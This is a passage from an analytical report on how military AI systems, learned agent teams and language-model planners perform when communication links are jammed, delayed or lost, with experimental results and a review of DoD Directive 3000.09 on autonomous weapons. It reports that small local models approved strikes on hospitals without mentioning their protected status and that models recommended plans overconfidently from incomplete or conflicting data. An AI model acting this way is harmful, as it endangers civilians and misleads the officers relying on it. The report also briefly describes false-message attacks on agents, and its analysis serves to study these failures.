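Reports can also contradict each other, especially after a partition, when two headquarters have each updated their own records. Large language models handle this badly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and scored their tactical decisions from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 with 40% of it removed, and 0.48 with 40% of the tactical data replaced by conflicting reports.

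The models tended to pick one account arbitrarily and disregard the contradiction. This makes false information more harmful than missing information, and an enemy can plant false information. The exact scores may be unreliable, because the three language models that did the scoring were among the nine tested. But this is unlikely to explain such a large drop within a single model.

### Teams that depend on messages

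Drones or robots that learn to coordinate by exchanging messages may come to depend on those messages in ways their designers did not plan. Suppose three drones have learned to search different woods by announcing where they are going. If the announcements stop, all three may fly to the most promising wood and leave the other two unsearched, even though each drone still works properly on its own.

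In the system that Hu and colleagues used, each agent broadcasts 32 variables with 32 possible values each, plus its last action, for a total of little more than 20 bytes. The receiving agent gives each message a weight, combines the messages into a summary of the team, updates its memory from that summary and then acts. The weights always add up to 100%, so if the agent leaves out missing messages, its own message and the few that arrive count for far more than they did in training. The distorted summary also enters the agent's memory, so it can affect decisions after the link returns.

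Filling the gap with each teammate's last message won even fewer games on average than leaving the gap empty. When each message independently has a 90% chance of failing, the average gap lasts ten steps. By then a teammate may have moved, changed its target or been destroyed.

Researchers have often trained teams of AI agents under unrealistic conditions. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) lists many studies that assume every message arrives complete and up to date. It notes that agents trained this way have no reason to stop sending. On a tactical network, constant sending could congest the channel and reveal the agents' positions. Other studies limit communication, but Madison and colleagues note that the limits are simple, such as a fixed set of shareable predictions, a maximum distance or a delay. DDIL can combine all these limits and change them during a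 mission, while each agent sees different information.

### High confidence and late answers

A system's stated confidence may not fall when its accuracy does. An image recogniser that must choose between a tank, a truck and an empty road typically divides 100% probability among the three, even if half the picture is missing. Its designers may have checked that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, but that check holds only for images like those they tested. The silent road is a more extreme case because each further silence raises the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

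Language models can write fluent plans even when key information is missing, so an officer might not notice what a plan leaves out. In the WARBENCH tests, once more than about 40% of the information was missing, models did not usually become cautious or ask for more. When the researchers hid the terrain and the location of civilians but left the troop numbers, models often just compared the numbers and recommended a plan. People misjudge bad links too. At Ivy Mass, soldiers mistook partial jamming for an equipment fault.

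A correct answer can also arrive too late. Li and colleagues ran three small models on a gaming laptop, and they took 27 to 31 seconds on average to make a decision. Compressing the models to use less memory cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds, still far above the researchers' five-second limit. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers 250 metres in 30 seconds, so the delay matters when choosing where to fire. It hardly matters for a supply plan, so the five-second limit is a poor test of whether the models would be useful to planners.

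### The strongest models are at the far end of the link

The most capable AI models run in data centres, which units in the field can reach only over a network. Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, reports that the Pentagon began offering a version of ChatGPT on 31 August for work with controlled but unclassified information. Staff officers cannot use the service when they lose their connection.

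In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018), Alexander Kott of the Army Research Laboratory rejected sending difficult computations to machines outside the battlefield because enemy interference would limit access to them. Small devices, however, have little electric power for computing.

Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the U.S. Army's data and AI projects, says that storage and computing barely constrain AI at the strategic level, but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Heininger (2025) reports in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that the Army is still working out which AI tools each echelon needs, from corps down to company and below.

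Memory explains much of the difference. A model with 20 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. One open model in WARBENCH has 397 billion parameters, so it takes up about 200 gigabytes at the same precision and needs a server. The laptop processor that Li and colleagues used draws about 150 watts, so a 150-watt-hour battery would run it for about an hour.

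How much a cut-off unit loses depends on how good local models are, and they have improved quickly. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) is now too pessimistic in arguing that language models need regional cloud services and might therefore be unusable in the field. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks.

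Larger servers narrow the gap further. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's overall index. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide for an army, since developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen.

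Two tests on military tasks give very different impressions of local models. EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells local models, trained one with 20 billion parameters on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compared it with GPT-5, then one of the best cloud models, on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The local model won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

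Some of those ties mean little, because the smallest set had only 142 questions. On the largest set, which had 5,000 questions, the local model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium and high effort. This is good evidence that a model on a laptop can store and recall doctrine. But the company has kept its questions secret, and answering a question about doctrine is easier than planning from incomplete reports.

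In WARBENCH, which tests planning, the three local models scored between 0.17 and 0.22 with complete information, against 0.84 for the best cloud model. Their decisions complied with the laws of war in 31% to 39% of cases, compared with 85% to 92% for the closed cloud models. The local models sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing the weights to four bits lowered compliance to between 8% and 15%.

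These results probably exaggerate the gap, because the local models had only three or four billion parameters, and a good laptop can run one several times larger. A division that keeps an up-to-date open model on its own server may lose little when its cloud connection fails, while a platoon with a handheld device may lose most of its access to useful planning advice. The switch to a local model is also risky if soldiers don't notice it, since they may trust the small model as much as the large one.

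*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) proposes a system that works without any outside connection. It looks up passages in stored documents and shows which ones support each answer. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Marines were considering networks that keep AI tools running without the cloud. Stored documents still go out of date during an outage, so a system that relies on them is more reliable for looking up a radar's dimensions than for finding its current location.

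### Updating models at the front

A model also needs updates as the enemy changes its equipment and tactics, but DDIL blocks the data needed to make them. Chan and colleagues point out that even a fairly small model needs raw or historical data in the same place as the computers that train it. A summary such as "two tanks at this position" is enough for a map but not for training a model to recognise a new type of tank.

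Sending 1,000 five-megabyte photographs would take 29 days over a 16 kbit/s radio, or 83 minutes over an 8 Mbit/s satellite link. Sending back a complete 10-gigabyte model would take 58 days by radio or nearly three hours by satellite. Engineers can often send only the changes to the model, which may be hundreds of times smaller, but they still need to receive the photographs first.

Most of the data that do arrive will come from units with good links. If engineers retrain a model on these data, it may improve everywhere except in the conditions where it fails most. A jammed brigade's mistakes would be the most useful training examples, but they are the least likely to reach the data centre. If they arrive only after the outage, the enemy may have changed its tactics again.

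The army wants to do part of this work in the field. Joe Welch told Heininger that developers and soldiers should be able to "fine-tune models at the edge". That would let a unit adapt its recogniser to local terrain or new camouflage without waiting for a link. It would also produce many versions of the recogniser, each trained on little data and probably tested less thoroughly than the original.

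Brigades using different versions of the same recogniser can distort the common operating picture even when every report arrives. Suppose brigades A and B each face 30 enemy vehicles covered with a new kind of netting. A has an updated recogniser and detects all 30, while B missed the update because it was cut off for two weeks, and its old version detects only five. On the division's map, the enemy seems to be concentrated in front of A, and the commander may move reserves to the wrong place.

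Agents that exchange learned messages could have an even worse problem if their models differ. The 32 variables in Hu and colleagues' system have no fixed meaning outside the model that produced them, and every agent uses the same parameters. If one drone gets a retrained model and its neighbour does not, their messages may arrive intact but mean something different to each. An error-detecting code would not catch this, because the messages have not changed in transit. Each message would also need a version number, so that a drone can tell when it can no longer interpret what a teammate sends.

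## How large are the failures in experiments, and which remedies help?

In published experiments, the damage from bad links ranges from almost nothing to near-total failure. Learned traffic-light controllers work about as well after losing half their messages. A single faulty message causes some teams of language models to fail almost every task they could otherwise do. Predicting the missing data or fetching it by another route can recover most of the lost performance. But researchers have mostly tested these remedies in small simulations, where even the degraded links are often far better than a tactical radio.

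### Teams of learning agents

One of the older remedies is to delete messages at random during training. *Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) tested this on a game in which six or eight pursuers had to surround two targets on a grid. Each pursuer could see only three squares in each direction, but its teammates sent it what they saw. The software deleted each teammate's whole message with a fixed probability and always kept the pursuer's own observation. With eight pursuers, each one can face 128 combinations of received and missing messages, so it learns not to rely on any one teammate.

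Kim and colleagues then broke links that had worked throughout training. With half the links broken, pursuers trained with message dropout caught more targets than those trained on perfect messages or those that had never communicated. With all the links broken, the pursuers that had never communicated did better than both other groups.

The method did not hurt performance on good links in this game. Deleting 20% to 30% of messages in training increased captures when every message arrived, because the agents had less information to make sense of at once. This gain may not carry over to other tasks, because ordinary training handled eight pursuers so badly here that they did worse with perfect messages than with none.

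*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes two later methods. One stores each teammate's last message and uses it when the next is lost, while the other has agents learn how long to wait for a late message. The paper criticises this line of work for being limited to specific scenarios.

Prediction has produced better results. Hu and colleagues trained game-playing agents on perfect messages and had them fight five kinds of battle, with 1,000 games for each entry in the table.

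| Battle | Wins with perfect messages | 90% lost, gaps left empty | 90% lost, gaps predicted | All messages discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight against eight | 81.8% | 74.3% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Mixed teams of five | 80.8% | 61.9% | 79.3% | 50.6% |
| Three against three | 93.0% | 81.4% | 91.6% | 70.9% |
| Five against six | 39.3% | 8.8% | 30.1% | 2.5% |
| Six against 24 | 57.9% | 13.5% | 52.5% | 6.1% |

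The same loss rate made the team win about a tenth less often in an eight-against-eight battle, but more than three-quarters less often when it was outnumbered. A team with a small margin for error probably needs closer coordination. Across the five battles, prediction recovered about four-fifths of the lost wins.

Herald, the module that makes the predictions, uses the messages that arrive to track how each teammate's state changes. When a message is missing, Herald estimates its contents and gives the estimate a confidence score, and the agent relies less on estimates with low scores. The researchers first train Herald on recordings of games with perfect messages, after deleting some of the messages. They then train it on games played with its own predictions. Skipping the second stage lowered the win rate by five percentage points in the battle against 24 opponents, because a team acting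 on predictions gets into situations that the original recordings don't contain.

Herald does not reduce performance on good links, since it passes every message through unchanged when none is missing. But poor predictions can be worse than none. The agents already had an internal model that could guess what their teammates would send. In four of the five battles, they won fewer games when they filled the gaps with its guesses than when they discarded every message, probably because errors accumulated over long gaps.

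Some systems lose much less performance, even without a remedy. *HALight* (2026) describes traffic-light controllers that share data with neighbouring junctions and train only on perfect links. Replacing up to half of the messages with zeros barely changed drivers' average travel time. A badly timed light delays drivers only a little, and the controller can correct it soon afterwards, whereas an artillery strike on the wrong field cannot be undone.

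*Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) also reports a gradual decline, for teams of four robots trained without any message loss. The robots plan only a short stretch of movement before planning again, so a decision based on missing data doesn't last long. But with 95% of messages lost, only one of the four robots completed its task in the example shown.

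### Vehicles that share what they see

Research on self-driving cars gives the clearest evidence that late data can be worse than no data. A vehicle can detect cars hidden from it by combining its own laser scans with data from a nearby vehicle. Researchers score the result by average precision, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, which rewards finding vehicles without false alarms. A detection counts only if the predicted box overlaps the real vehicle by a set amount, usually 50%, or 70% in a stricter version.

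*Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception* (Lei, Ren and colleagues, 2022) showed in simulation that a vehicle using badly delayed data from its neighbours could do worse than one working alone. Their remedy, SyncNet, stores the last three sets of data from each neighbour and estimates what that neighbour sees now. It blends the estimate with the latest data received, having learned how much of each to use for a given delay. At short delays the received data are better, because errors in the estimate do more harm than the delay.

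Lei and colleagues trained SyncNet for different networks by starting with short delays, gradually raising them to two seconds, and then varying them at random. SyncNet improved detection by up to 15.6%. Even when the data were two seconds old, vehicles using it did better than a vehicle alone.

Real vehicles also misjudge their own position, and the combination of these errors with delayed data is harder to fix. In *CoAnchor*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) took recordings from real roads, delayed the neighbour's data by 200 milliseconds, and added random errors to each vehicle's position and heading, typically about 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees. The table uses the 50% overlap standard.

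| Method | Good data | Late data with position errors |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle alone | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| CoST | 74.1 | 51.8 |
| ERMVP | 78.4 | 53.2 |
| CoAlign, which corrects positions | 72.6 | 53.6 |
| CoAlign plus a delay correction | 74.8 | 61.0 |
| CoAnchor | 77.7 | 67.0 |

Three of the sharing methods performed worse than the vehicle working alone. A car at 50 km/h moves almost three metres during a 200-millisecond delay, so the combined picture can show it twice or in the wrong place. The vehicle then has to select between its own correct observation and a neighbour's outdated one.

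CoAnchor corrects the neighbour's position using objects that were visible to both vehicles when the neighbour recorded its data. It then predicts each object's current position, assuming constant speed, and compares it with what the vehicle detects now. Matches that no longer fit get less weight in the next correction. The constant-speed assumption is reasonable for a fifth of a second, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail over longer delays or when objects manoeuvre.

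The experiments also show that a remedy can make results worse when the problem it addresses is absent. When data arrived 100 milliseconds late but had no position errors, the delay correction alone scored 78.8. Adding CoAlign lowered the score to 73.2 because it sometimes matched the wrong objects and changed positions that were already right.

Another remedy is to give the model the age of each input. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) describes a system that starts from the neighbour's last data. A network that receives the age of each input then computes changes to those data, and the system applies the changes mainly where it has detected objects. If the network has learned nothing useful, the original data pass through almost unchanged.

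On recordings of real traffic, delaying the data by an average of 500 milliseconds lowered this system's score from 66.4 to 63.5 under the stricter 70% standard, while a rival called LRCP fell from 66.9 to 61.1. This system therefore scored 0.5 points lower than LRCP without the delay and 2.4 points higher with it. If data always arrived either on time or that late, this system would have the better average score once data was late more than about 17% of the time. Tolerating delay does not always mean a lower score on good links, since on a simulated data set the same design beat its rivals even without delay.

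Any such correction has limits. With an average delay of 0.3 seconds, adjusting the old data only for the vehicles' own movement scored 62.2, the full system scored 64.0, and a version given the ideal correction scored 66.0. Using the data's age and a short history therefore achieved only about half of the possible improvement. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026), which gives older data less weight, worked well at delays of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds but much less well at 0.7 seconds.

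### Damaged images and scattered training

Losing part of the shared data did less harm than receiving it late. When Yazgan and colleagues blanked out whole blocks of the neighbour's data, the score fell by only 1.2 points without delay and 1.4 points with a 500-millisecond delay. But the vehicle's own sensors still worked, whereas a headquarters that receives one damaged drone video has no second view to compensate.

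In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam found that the image recognisers of the time stayed accurate on ordinary photographs until JPEG compression made the quality very low, but lost accuracy much sooner with blur and noise. A unit with a slow link may therefore do better to compress a sharp photograph fairly heavily than to send a blurred one. The result is old, and it concerns everyday objects that fill much of the frame, not a distant vehicle a few pixels long.

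Engineers can also train recognisers on images with the compression and missing blocks they expect in the field. This reduces errors caused by differences between training and field images, but it cannot restore lost detail.

Bad links can also distort a model during training. In federated learning, each unit trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the changes to a server, which averages them. Suppose a desert unit connects in every round and a forest unit connects in one round out of ten, and each trains its copy thoroughly before sending the changes. In the other nine rounds, the shared model reflects only the desert unit's latest training, so it will probably recognise tanks better on sand than among trees.

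The server could count the forest unit's changes ten times as heavily when they arrive, but the model would swing sharply in that round. The server could instead store each unit's last changes and reuse them until new ones arrive, a steadier method that Gu, Huang and colleagues proposed in *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* (2021) and tested on standard collections of small images. In a war the stored changes could go out of date, for example if the enemy adopts new camouflage while the forest unit is cut off. Kott argued in 2018 that battlefield learning would have to work over intermittent links, but did not report an experiment.

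### Teams of language models

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of language-model agents on 100 tasks, such as repairing software and finding information on websites. In a typical team, one agent plans, another gathers evidence, a third checks it and a fourth decides. The researchers interfered with one message in each run by dropping it, delaying it past its deadline, removing part of it, changing its content or replacing it with an old one.

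Of the 15,882 runs with a faulty message, 80.2% failed. Some of those would have failed anyway, so the following rates cover only runs in which the same team succeeded without the fault. Teams that passed work along a chain or through a supervisor failed in about 97% of these runs, while teams with an extra direct path from the evidence-gatherer to the decision-maker failed in 37% to 62%, depending on the language model.

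Changing the team's layout helped far more than changing the model. In matched comparisons, adding the direct path fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026. A stronger model might detect more problems, but it still couldn't recover evidence that never reached it unless it could request that evidence again.

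The extra path looks better in this experiment than it would under jamming, because the software copied the evidence onto that path before damaging the original message, so the copy was always sound. In a follow-up test, the researchers applied the same fault to every path, and none of the 18 runs succeeded, even with all protections switched on. Two routes through the same jammed valley would likewise fail together.

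Having a chance to look again for lost information also helps. In 110 runs of a website-administration task, researchers dropped an observation while an agent was still browsing. The agent succeeded in 74 of the 82 runs where it received the information again, and failed in all 28 where it did not.

When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of the failed runs with complete records continued without any immediate sign of trouble. In one example, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team's answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. This strict scoring overstates the number of wrong answers, but it is a sensible standard for a command system because an officer approving a strike needs to see the evidence.

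In a separate set of 3,600 runs, the researchers introduced lower-level network faults, such as lost packets and delays, and 36% had no effect that the agents could see, presumably because network software repaired many of them. The 80.2% is therefore also not the share of network faults that would break a team. Network software would repair fewer faults on a slow tactical radio, where even TCP can fail.

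Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. Resending lost requests and ignoring duplicates raised success from zero to 100% for those two faults. Checking each message against a list of required evidence, and fetching the evidence again if any was missing, raised success from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete messages. This check did not reduce success on good links. Both results have limited generality because the tests covered a narrow set of tasks and the second attempt could use a working link. The check would still be useful to a cut-off unit, because software that detects missing evidence can report the gap instead of recommending a strike.

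### MARLIN, a learned controller for the network itself

AI can also help manage a bad link. In 2023 Galliera and colleagues trained MARLIN, the system that adjusts how much data a sender keeps in transit, on an emulated network, where real software sends real traffic over links whose speed, delay and losses the researchers control. Ten seconds into each transfer, the link switched from satellite to a slower UHF radio.

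Every tenth of a second, MARLIN uses recent delays, losses and acknowledgements to raise or lower the amount of data in transit by a percentage. In training, it is rewarded for using the available capacity and penalized for causing packets to be resent. It was trained on 500,000 such decisions, equivalent to about 14 hours of traffic. The researchers then compared it with TCP and with Mockets, the tactical program designed to keep the link full.

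| Method | Average time to send 600 kilobytes | Average packets resent, with 3% loss on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Mockets | 10.6 seconds | 142 |
| MARLIN | 19.3 seconds | 12 |
| TCP | 22.2 seconds | 53 |

Mockets was much faster, but it had two advantages in the test. The average Mockets transfer finished just after the switch, so it probably sent most of the file over the faster link. The researchers also set Mockets to match the capacity of each link, while MARLIN had to detect the change itself. A unit that loses its satellite link unexpectedly could not prepare Mockets this way.

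The choice between the two programs depends on who else needs the channel. MARLIN's main benefit is that it leaves more of the channel for other users, because it resends one-twelfth as many packets. That matters a great deal to a battalion sharing one radio channel, but little to a unit sending one urgent file on an empty one.

Varying the network during training helps only within the range of conditions covered. MARLIN trained with 3% loss on the radio link and also worked with lower losses, but its training always included the same switch between links at the same moment. The other traffic in the emulation adapted perfectly to the slower link, which real users' traffic would not do. Galliera and colleagues call the results promising but limited to that scenario. They do not show how MARLIN would behave if a jammer kept switching on and off.

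### When to send, and when to ignore the network

An agent can reduce its dependence on a link by learning when a message is worth sending. In *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network*, an agent decides when to send queries to a remote server. It tracks the age of the newest data it has received, which rises at each step when nothing arrives. The agent can then learn to query only when fresh data would change its decision.

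A fixed rule can achieve some of the same savings. A platoon walking at five kilometres an hour sends 60 reports in an hour if it reports every minute, but only 20 if it reports every 250 metres. Sending fewer reports also makes the platoon harder to locate. But it would still need to send an occasional "still here" message so headquarters can tell a halt from a failed radio.

Software also needs to detect when conditions differ from those in its training. It can track how many messages arrive and how old they are, and raise an alarm when either falls outside its training range. That would catch a long outage but not a false position in a message that arrives on time. To catch a false position, the software has to compare the message with another source, as CoAnchor does when it checks a neighbour's data against the vehicle's own view.

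The simplest response to an alarm is for the vehicle to ignore its neighbour's data. In the road tests by Li and colleagues, ERMVP scored 53.2 with bad data, against 59.9 for a vehicle alone, so this rule would gain almost seven points without any better AI. On good data the vehicle would keep ERMVP's score of 78.4, provided the alarm never went off by mistake. But at ten images a second, an alarm that is wrong for 5% of images would go off by mistake about once every two seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row would prevent most of these false alarms, but the vehicle would use bad data for a little longer.

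Ignoring the network is a poor fallback for agents that have learned to depend on each other. Hu and colleagues' agents won 13.5% of their battles against 24 opponents when a tenth of the messages arrived, but only 6.1% when the agents discarded every message. Such a team needs a second set of behaviours trained for working alone, like those of the pursuers that had never communicated. But if one drone switches while its teammates still expect its messages, the team may coordinate worse than if all the drones had used either method throughout. Kim and colleagues compared separate teams and did not test a switch during a mission.

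### How far do the results carry over?

The links in the vehicle experiments are much better than most of an army's. In Yazgan and colleagues' comparison, their own system sends about one megabyte at a time, and LRCP sends 6.45. Over a 16 kbit/s radio, those transmissions would take more than eight minutes and almost an hour, respectively. Compression could make them several times smaller, but not small enough for a vehicle that needs an update every tenth of a second. Yazgan and colleagues tested average delays of up to half a second, while the tactical radio that Rebolo and colleagues measured took almost a second for a message and its reply. These results are relevant to military vehicles with short-range, high-capacity links, but much less relevant to a company on a voice radio.

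Hu and colleagues' messages would fit within a tactical radio's capacity much better. Each is little more than 20 bytes, so six agents sending twice a second would need only about 2 kbit/s before overhead. But the tests may not reflect how messages are lost in the field. The main test dropped each message independently. Herald also worked when losses came in bursts, but the bursts only lengthened the average gap from ten steps to about 14. When a platoon loses 70% of its reports in outages averaging 20 minutes, the gaps are six times as long as with independent losses. Predictions that hold for 14 steps of a computer game may be useless after a vehicle has been behind a hill for an hour.

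Hu and colleagues also injected false messages into the game. Their most damaging attack used knowledge of the receiving agent's internal state to choose which changes to make, and it did serious harm even when it altered at most ten of a message's 33 fields. A checking module restored much of the performance, but they trained a separate module for each kind of attack. A real enemy would be a harder test, because it would not reveal which kind it had chosen and could switch once the defence began to work.

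The experiment also shows how artificial such tests can be. One weaker attack helped the team because the false messages always got through, while 90% of the genuine ones did not, and a false message with ten wrong fields still had 23 correct ones. In war, an enemy able to jam genuine messages and insert false ones would have no reason to supply so much accurate information.

The research has another weakness besides the simple communication limits in most studies. Madison and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory also noted in 2024 that existing methods could not reliably predict what teammates would do when each agent saw only part of the situation and the others changed their behaviour. Herald partly addresses this by predicting teammates through long gaps in communication. But all its agents use the same trained policy, which makes them far easier to predict than a mixture of soldiers,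 drones and vehicles from different manufacturers.

Newer tests do not always include bad links. *CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark of whether language-model agents pass messages along correctly, has no lost, late, reordered or corrupted messages. Even so, small models made routing errors, and larger ones succeeded less often as messages had to travel further. A military team of such agents would have these problems in addition to those caused by the network.

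No public study appears to have tested the AI in a fielded command system under realistic DDIL. NGC2's field exercises included real jamming, but the army has not published how accurately the system's AI recognised targets or drafted plans with good and bad links, though it may have measured this privately. In Europe, Sofia and colleagues proposed in August 2026 to start adversarial testing by 2027, build an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029, and validate systems under real operational conditions only in 2029 and 2030.

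## Who decides when the link to the commander is down?

A company commander who loses contact with headquarters still has to carry out orders, lead soldiers and deal with an enemy. In the 19th century, when orders travelled by horse and telegraph, the Prussian army taught officers to act on the purpose of an order when its details no longer fitted the situation. The modern version is mission command, in which a commander states the intent and leaves subordinates to choose how to achieve it.

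### Authority that expires

A brigade might order a company to hold a bridge until 18:00 so that two battalions can cross the river. If the order says only "hold the bridge until 18:00" and the company is cut off, it may stay after both battalions have crossed. A company commander who also knows the purpose can leave once they have crossed, or move to protect a ford if they start using that instead.

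Before the link fails, the brigade has to delegate the decisions that intent does not settle, including who may use artillery, airspace and other shared resources, and who may destroy the bridge. It might let the company destroy the bridge if the company has been out of contact for 30 minutes and enemy tanks are in sight, and end that permission when contact returns. Chan and colleagues distinguish temporary delegations like this one from lasting changes in who decides, and warn that neither should go further than the mission requires.

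The company has to be able to observe each condition for itself, because a message withdrawing the permission might not arrive. "Until both battalions have crossed" works if the company can see the bridge, but "until the division changes its plan" doesn't work because the company might not hear of the change.

Even "30 minutes out of contact" is hard to apply, because jamming can block a link in only one direction. The company may hear nothing and conclude that it is cut off, while the brigade receives all its reports and sends supply trucks towards the bridge. A sensible order would therefore require the company to announce by radio that it is about to use its authority, even if it hears no reply.

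### Switching to a simpler arrangement

NATO researchers use the term C2 agility for a force's ability to change how it runs itself. They describe each arrangement by who holds the right to decide, who interacts with whom, and how widely information spreads. Chan and colleagues list five arrangements, which work roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who interacts | What units share |
|---|---|---|---|
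| Conflicted | Each unit, for itself | Nobody outside the unit | Nothing |
| De-conflicted | Each unit, inside agreed limits | Units settling those limits | Boundaries and timings |
| Coordinated | Each unit, within a linked plan | Staffs whose tasks depend on each other | The parts of the plan they have in common |
| Collaborative | Units plan together | Most units, often | A common picture |
| Edge | Whoever is best placed | Anyone who needs to | Nearly everything |

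Decision rights, interaction and information usually increase together, so the five arrangements lie along the diagonal of a graph with these three as its axes. A unit that has deliberately cut its links is "off the diagonal" because it has wide authority but little information and few people to talk to.

Suppose jamming begins while three companies are clearing a town together using a shared live map. They can fall back from a collaborative arrangement to a de-conflicted one, in which each company takes a third of the town and nobody moves or fires across the main roads. This is slower, because a company that finishes early cannot help its neighbour, but the companies are less likely to shoot at each other.

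Switching to stricter boundaries when the link fails is dangerous because a company that has lost its link may treat a road as a boundary while another that still has its link crosses it. It would be safer to draw the boundaries in advance and let a company cross only while it is in contact with the neighbour on the other side. A company that loses contact then may not cross, and it does not have to tell anyone that the stricter rule now applies.

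Allies make this harder because they differ in their equipment and their willingness to delegate. Chan and colleagues note that NATO researchers call working arrangements between such partners "harmonization agreements." The partners need to settle these agreements, like delegated authority, while they can still communicate.

### Good links and lost practice

Reliable links make mission command harder to practise. A general who can watch a platoon's drone video can also tell its lieutenant which house to enter. Sometimes the general will be right, because a higher headquarters may know something the platoon doesn't, but the lieutenant still loses a chance to decide alone.

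Pence warns that commanders used to good links may cope badly when they suddenly lose them. Staffs may also be out of practice. Without drones and satellite images, a headquarters depends on what scouts say or write. Interpreting those reports, which have gaps and biases, takes different procedures and training.

This is an experienced officer's judgement, not a measurement, but arithmetic makes it plausible. If links work 95% of the time in a ten-day exercise, subordinates are cut off for only 12 hours, some of which they will spend asleep. Commanders can give subordinates more practice by staying silent while the links work. Good links do not have to centralise decisions. In the VII Corps example from 1991, subordinates who overheard a radio report began preparing before the corps commander gave an order.

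### What a drone does when it loses its operator

An uncrewed vehicle that loses contact with its operator usually follows instructions set before the mission. It can stop, return, continue its task or choose what to do next.

A ground robot can stop most easily, though it may then block a road or be captured. A quadcopter can hover or land, but if it hovers inside a jammed area, it will probably stay jammed until its battery runs out. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it has to circle.

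A drone that loses its link can be saved by returning to its crew, if it can find the way. Jammers often block satellite navigation as well as the control link, and a drone that estimates its position from speed and direction gradually drifts off course. An error of 5% of the distance flown would put it 500 metres off after 10 kilometres. A returning drone may also lead the enemy to its crew. Going back only to the last place where the link worked, and trying to reconnect from there, avoids some of these problems. Many attack drones don't carry enough fuel or battery power for either option.

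Continuing the mission without a link works well for a drone that is photographing a bridge or delivering supplies, because it can finish the job without new information. It works less well for a strike on a moving vehicle, because the target can move after the operator has lost the ability to redirect the drone or call it off. A drone flying at 100 km/h with 10 kilometres left needs six minutes to arrive, and in that time a vehicle moving at 30 km/h could travel three kilometres.

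The last option, in which the drone chooses for itself, covers two different abilities. In one, the operator picks out a particular tank, the link fails, and the drone's software keeps following that tank, which mainly requires reliable tracking. In the other, the drone searches an area and selects a tank that no person has seen. The software must then also tell a tank from a tractor, and an enemy tank from a friendly one, with nobody to correct it.

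An enemy who learns how a drone is set to respond to a lost link can exploit that setting, whatever it is. If the drone always returns, the enemy can defeat its mission just by jamming it. Pence retells a similar case from the Second World War, when British bombers carried rear-facing radars to warn of fighters. The radars saved lives until the Germans built equipment that homed in on them.

A drone's instructions can change during the mission, much as a company's authority does. For example, the drone might return if the link fails before an operator has confirmed a target, and attack only that target if the link fails afterwards. In either case, it would break off after two minutes.

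### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets after activation without further input from an operator. A drone that follows a tank chosen by its operator is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that selects its own target is autonomous.

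The directive bans neither kind and has no separate rule for lost communications. It requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, or else to break off or get more input from the operator. A cut-off weapon can't get more input, so it must break off unless it can stay within its limits, in which case the directive lets it carry on. Something unexpected is much less likely to happen within two minutes and a circle 500 metres in radius, which covers less than a square kilometre, than within six hours and a square 50 kilometres across, which covers 2,500 square kilometres.

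The Department of Defense's 2012 directive was more explicit about lost communications than its 2023 replacement. It required designers to ensure that, if communications were lost, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 directive omits that sentence, but Human Rights Watch (2023) observes that it still lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure.

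The omission probably matters less than it first appears. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it does not qualify as semi-autonomous. In most cases three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The omitted text gave engineers a plain instruction about a specific failure. The general duty to minimise failures still covers that failure but is easier to interpret loosely.

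Some defensive weapons don't need that senior review, including operator-supervised guns or missiles that protect a base from incoming objects such as drones and rockets. The operator may supervise them over a network from somewhere else. By definition, though, the design must let the operator stop the weapon even after a failure, and jamming can cause a failure. One solution is a weapon that fires only while it receives a permission signal, but an enemy could then switch off the base's defences by jamming that signal. A weapon that doesn't need the signal would go on firing unsupervised if its link were jammed. For a fixed base, the best solution seems to be a second link, preferably a cable.

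### The 2026 revision

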